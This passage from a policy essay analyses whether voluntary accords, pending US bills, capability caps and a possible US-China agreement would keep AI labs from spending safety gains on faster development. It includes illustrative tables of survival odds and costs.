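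The accord is a safety standard alone, in the terms used here. Gan concludes from the model of three racing labs that the accord won't slow the race, because each lab still gains as much as before from going faster. Audits can lower the risk by increasing safety effort, but the labs then offset about a quarter of the gain. Turning the accord into law would make the audits binding but still let each lab choose its own speed.

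This conclusion assumes that labs can't react to one another. If audits showed labs their rivals' progress sooner, they could make it easier for labs to hold back, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model. But the accord doesn't require companies to publish audit results, so rivals may learn little from them.

The signatories could not easily add a limit on the speed of development by themselves. They have agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and Gan notes that even these meetings may raise antitrust concerns, since competitors who agree to slow down closely resemble a cartel. A voluntary limit would also need enforcement to last. In *A Blueprint for a Federal Framework*, OpenAI argues that the pace of AI should be decided through democratic processes, not by any one lab.

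Campaigners for stricter rules have often asked for standards too. In a September letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and many other groups called for binding safety standards, compulsory independent audits and no repeal of stronger state laws. They described these measures as a minimum, and none of the measures limits how fast AI is developed or how capable it becomes.

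Congress had three serious bills before it in early December. According to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that evaluates advanced models and can block dangerous ones. None had become law. They differ most in what they would limit:

| Proposal | Main rule | Likely effect on a safety gain |
|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | Voluntary controls and audits | Companies are free to spend it on capability |
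| FRONTIER Act | Evaluations and power to block models, but no binding federal safety standards | Much the same, unless the regulator blocks a model |
| MONITOR Act | Government approval before release | Depends on the test for approval |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Evaluators inside companies, liability and possible limits on capability growth | The growth limits could preserve it |

The last column is an inference from the three rules compared earlier. Under the MONITOR Act, a regulator that approved any model below a fixed level of risk would be setting a ceiling on risk, and developers could get stronger models approved by improving their safeguards. If the regulator also considered the model's capability, approval could work as a cap. A rule on release also does little about a model that a company uses only for its own research.

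The SAFE AI Act draft comes closest to a cap, because it would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Such a limit keeps a safety gain from speeding up development. Companies may still reach the same capability level in the end, but they would do so later and after more safety research. Hashim and colleagues report that most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start, which is as long as the full-speed race in the AI Futures Project's example.

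The AI Futures Project would begin with the simplest measures. Its first step is a temporary pause on improving frontier models, which the government could enforce by making companies use all their computing power to serve customers. Minimum computing shares or a limit on the models used for research would follow, and a ceiling on risk would come last, once competent assessors exist. This order fits the comparison above, since the early steps rely on things that auditors can already count. The project also recommends testing a safety minimum of 5 to 20 percent immediately.

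### What slowing down costs

Delay deprives customers of services even if it works. Under the plan in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* that reduces customers' services by 13 percent over five years, they get none for the first two. Gan designed the plan for a regulator that promises both a ceiling on risk and a delay of no more than a year, but can be sure only that safety research is at least 69 percent as productive as assumed.

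If the regulator can rule out values below the assumed one, the cheapest plan includes 7.5 months of safety research and costs 4.1 percent over five years, although it still costs about half over the first two years. Below 57 percent, no plan satisfies both promises. Funding research that measures how much safety work reduces danger could therefore make a limit much cheaper, regardless of the research's direct effect on safety.

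The deadline in this calculation represents a foreign rival. The AI Futures Project estimates that the United States leads China by four to eight months, but that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped, because much of its progress comes from copying American models and methods. Slowing American companies would therefore also slow Chinese ones. Weak security adds to this effect, because others may steal the models that leading companies build.

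A cap on one side still loses part of the safety gain. In the contest for a prize of 2, suppose both developers start at C = 0.5 and S doubles from 2 to 4 for both:

| Who is under a cap of 0.5 | Capability of the two developers | Survival | Offset ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1 and 1 | 61% | 1 |
| One | 0.5 and 0.83 | 72% | 0.36 |
| Both | 0.5 and 0.5 | 78% | 0 |

The foreign rival responds to the safety gain by moving only to 0.83, because it is already ahead. The capped developer's chance of winning falls from 50 to 37.5 percent. Its expected payoff is still slightly higher than with no cap on either side, at 1.25 instead of 1.21, because the lower danger outweighs the lower chance of winning. These numbers are only an illustration, and a country that regarded defeat as nearly as bad as catastrophe would weigh this trade-off differently.

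An agreement between the United States and China would keep the whole gain and could last much longer. The AI Futures Project thinks the United States could get at most a year or so of extra time by acting alone, but an international agreement could provide years or even decades. Its *AI 2040: Plan A* describes the United States and China pausing for a couple of years. Semafor wrote that the plan "reads a bit like a fairy tale", because leaders would have to set aside politics and greed together.

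A long agreement also creates a risk if companies keep buying chips that they aren't allowed to use for frontier research. If the agreement then collapsed, those chips could allow a much faster takeoff than the one it prevented. In *Plan A*, the AI Futures Project proposes addressing this by letting each side destroy the other's computing power if the agreement fails.
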